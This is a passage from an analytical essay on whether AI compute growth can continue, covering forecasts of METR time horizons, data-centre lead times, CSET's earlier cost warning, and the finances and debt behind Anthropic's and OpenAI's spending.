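The AI developers' own spending on compute has grown even faster, by fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of all AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 4.4-fold a year (OpenAI's spending growth plus better price-performance) while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all the industry's compute by about the end of 2027. Either their growth slows before then or the industry's speeds up. Epoch AI considers a large acceleration unlikely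 without dramatic economic changes, since AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The horizon $Y$ depends on the compute $C$ used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency $A$ of the training methods. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute $E$, and each gain can make the next one harder to find:

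$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, which grows at a rate $g$. They also take $F$ to be a power law, so that each 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by $\gamma$ percent. The growth rate of the horizon is then

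$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

The factors multiplying $g$ are constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Compute drives efficiency as well as training, so in this model better methods can't make up for a shortage of compute.

The evidence for the power law is that the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. But the growth rates of any two exponential trends have a constant ratio, whether or not one trend causes the other, so the causal claim depends on the model's assumptions.

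Whitfill and colleagues also ran a more direct test by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because training methods hardly change within a family. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The estimated $\gamma$ is 0.454, so with the same methods, tenfold more compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains tapered off somewhat in the largest models.

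They projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that price-performance would improve as fast as it had since 2018.

On the simple trend, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2029. With the slowdown it arrives in 2033. At 80% success, one-month tasks arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer because models reach the 80% milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction $f$ of its old rate at time $t_0$, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at time $T$ is late by

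$$D = \left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)(T-t_0).$$

If growth falls to a third of its old rate three years from now, a milestone due in four years arrives two years late, and one due in six years arrives six years late. The seven-year figure depends heavily on when the slowdown starts and how severe it is. It also assumes constant returns to compute. When Whitfill and colleagues let the returns diminish, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest they might, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

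### Does better software need more compute?

The largest uncertainty is whether efficiency would keep improving if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. They also have a version of the model in which efficiency depends on research staff as well as compute. With their central estimates, flat spending at a company growing like OpenAI would have these long-run effects on a horizon that now doubles every 131 days, METR's trend since 2023:

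| What efficiency depends on | Share of the old growth rate left | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 26% | 17 months |
| Compute and staff, with staff still growing 60% a year | 36% | 12 months |
| Neither, so it keeps its pace | 60% | 7 months |

Even in the first case, the horizon keeps growing because chips keep getting cheaper. The full slowdown would also take time to appear. If doubling experimental compute doubles the pace of research, about half of the slowdown in efficiency gains would still be to come nearly two years after spending leveled off.

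Older data give some evidence against a fixed link between efficiency and compute. CSET reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 25-fold in six years, or 1.7-fold a year. Meanwhile, the compute used by the largest models rose 300,000-fold, or about eightfold a year. Language models' efficiency later improved about twice as fast, even though compute grew more slowly. This is only a loose test, because images and language are different problems and the largest training runs are a poor measure of experimental compute.

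AI's own contribution to research is a more serious challenge to the model. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI without needing more compute. Yet METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. If that is right, compute growth alone no longer determines how fast capabilities grow. According to Financial Express, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, though writing code is only part of research.

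AI agents that do research also run on compute, so flat spending would limit their numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute can support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If this gain continued and price-performance kept improving, the number of agents could still grow about 2.6-fold a year with flat spending. In the version of the model with staff, however, research labour would have to grow about 15-fold a year to offset flat spending completely, so each agent would also have to become much more useful. The 15-fold figure uses rough estimates for OpenAI, but it suggests that AI research would soften a funding slowdown more easily than cancel it.

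### When construction takes longer than raising the money

Money doesn't turn into compute at once. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at different levels of investment:

| Compute investment | What the developer needs | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
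| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait for results. Long waits slow growth because investors are uncertain about returns. Epoch AI expects them to fund one increase, see what it earns, and only then fund the next. If every round is tenfold and takes $L$ years, compute investment can grow at most $10^{1/L}$-fold a year. The limit is 3.2-fold a year when a round takes two years and 1.7-fold when it takes four and a half.

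OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer waits would push the date to around 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay it by only about two years, but Epoch AI's date is later because the delays accumulate from one round to the next.

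Spending has not slowed in this way so far. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is almost four times the roughly $13 billion a year it was spending in mid-2025. The record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. One reason is that companies have not waited for the results of one round of investment before starting the next. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and five data centres went ahead in parallel. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

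The longest delays are still to come, because a new chip factory takes years to build, no matter how many orders its owner has. Microsoft has already faced a smaller delay and, according to Fitzgerald, cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late delivering capacity.

### An earlier warning about costs

CSET warned in January 2022 that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it recently had. If the price of compute had stayed constant, the largest training run would have cost $3.5 billion by October 2022 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027. CSET therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years, and thought it might already have broken.

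Training compute fell behind CSET's trend line, which implied a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2021. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, over three years later. By then the trend line would have risen about 2,000-fold from its 2021 level.

From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok-3, the compute used for the largest models still grew at least 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. That was roughly half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale, but much faster than Moore's law. CSET had correctly predicted that growth would slow without ending abruptly, but it could not calculate the new rate from the evidence that the earlier one was unsustainable.

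A change in the assumed growth rate of spending can move a forecast by years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* extrapolated slower growth than CSET did and projected that the cost of the largest training run would pass $233 billion in 2032, eight years later than on CSET's trend.

CSET also worried that data traffic between processors would stop developers from using many more chips at once. One of the largest models at the time had trained on 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that developers could go much further. Grok-3's data centre later had over 100,000. CSET expected efficiency gains to be too small to make up for slower compute growth. But the best AI models improved faster after 2024 than before, so slower growth in training compute does not necessarily mean slower growth in ability.

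### Reasons to expect disappointing returns

Companies are committing to spend far more than they currently earn. Anthropic has committed $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If compute continues to take about 59% of revenue, as it did that quarter, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $150 billion a year to pay this over ten years, which is 2.2 times its third-quarter rate. To pay it over five years, it needs about $300 billion a year, or 4.5 times that rate.

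Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. The company also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025.

The four data-centre operators need about $190 billion a year from their $730 billion of equipment, after running costs, to earn 10% a year over its five-year life. Their operating cash flow from all their businesses is rising by about $130 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because much of the equipment isn't running yet and some of it has nothing to do with AI. But the companies can't count on every AI product to raise profits. Finance.ua reports that Google's managers admitted AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links.

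The four operators lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* cites a Reuters report that some unnamed current and prospective investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

A disappointment at one AI company could also spread, because its suppliers share its risks. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and others bought shares in Anthropic in November. Broadcom has also guaranteed much of the debt that pays for Anthropic's chips. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would lose both money and a large customer.

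### Reasons to expect returns to hold up

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute costs. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent about $1.70 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. In the same months of 2026 it spent about 57 cents, while revenue had grown 13-fold. That improvement paused during 2026, with spending at about 54 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half and 59 cents in the third quarter. The company made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter, and few businesses have come this close to breaking even while growing so fast.

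Customers are also spending more. Over one year, the number of Anthropic customers who spend at least $100,000 annually rose from about 950 to 11,900, and existing customers now spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Cloud computing, which includes renting out AI chips, grew by 39% at Amazon and 48% at Microsoft. Rising spending suggests that buyers find the products useful, but it doesn't show that they raise the buyers' profits. Some of it may pay for experiments that companies later abandon.

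Lenders have taken some of the risk. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's building programme, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips. The other $4.5 billion is unsupported and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part. If lenders expected to lose half their money in a default, the 2.75-point gap would cover a default risk of about 5.5% a year. This probably overstates the risk they see, because lenders also want compensation for uncertainty and the supported debt has first claim on the chips. This suggests lenders think a default is possible but unlikely in any one year.

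Share buyers also paid more for Anthropic's shares than the price range the company had first set. The shares closed their first day 17% above the IPO price, even as US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The evidence favours continued funding over the next year or two, because revenue is still rising quickly and the money for near-term commitments is already available. The evidence is much weaker for later years, because larger commitments fall due then and the four operators can't double their spending every year while their cash flow grows by 24%.

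### How to tell why compute has slowed

Growth in compute could slow because returns disappoint, because chips or power run short, or because companies deliberately pause. A chart of training compute might look the same in each case, but prices and orders would differ:

| Cause | Chip rental prices | Orders and construction | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing returns | Fall | Buyers cancel | Growth from cheaper chips and better methods |
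| Shortage of chips or power | Rise | Deliveries run late | Growth at the pace of new supply |
| Deliberate pause | Little change at first | Continue at first | Partial catch-up when training resumes |

In 2026 compute appeared to be in short supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In May Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Microsoft attributed its lower spending plan to late deliveries, which also fits a shortage.

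AI companies could also pause deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone. Compute would keep accumulating during a pause. If installed compute were growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that stopped training for six months could resume with about 1.6 times as much.

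One cause can also lead to another. A shortage raises the price of chips, which lowers the return on buying them, and a long pause would delay the revenue companies need to repay their debts. The stated reason for a spending cut is therefore useful mainly early in a slowdown.

A collapse in funding would leave behind cheap compute, as the telecommunications crash left cheap fibre, but researchers could use the surplus for only a few years. The fibre remained useful for a decade, and chips lose their value much faster. If price-performance keeps improving by 46% a year, a dollar spent on new chips five years from now will buy almost seven times as much compute as it does today.
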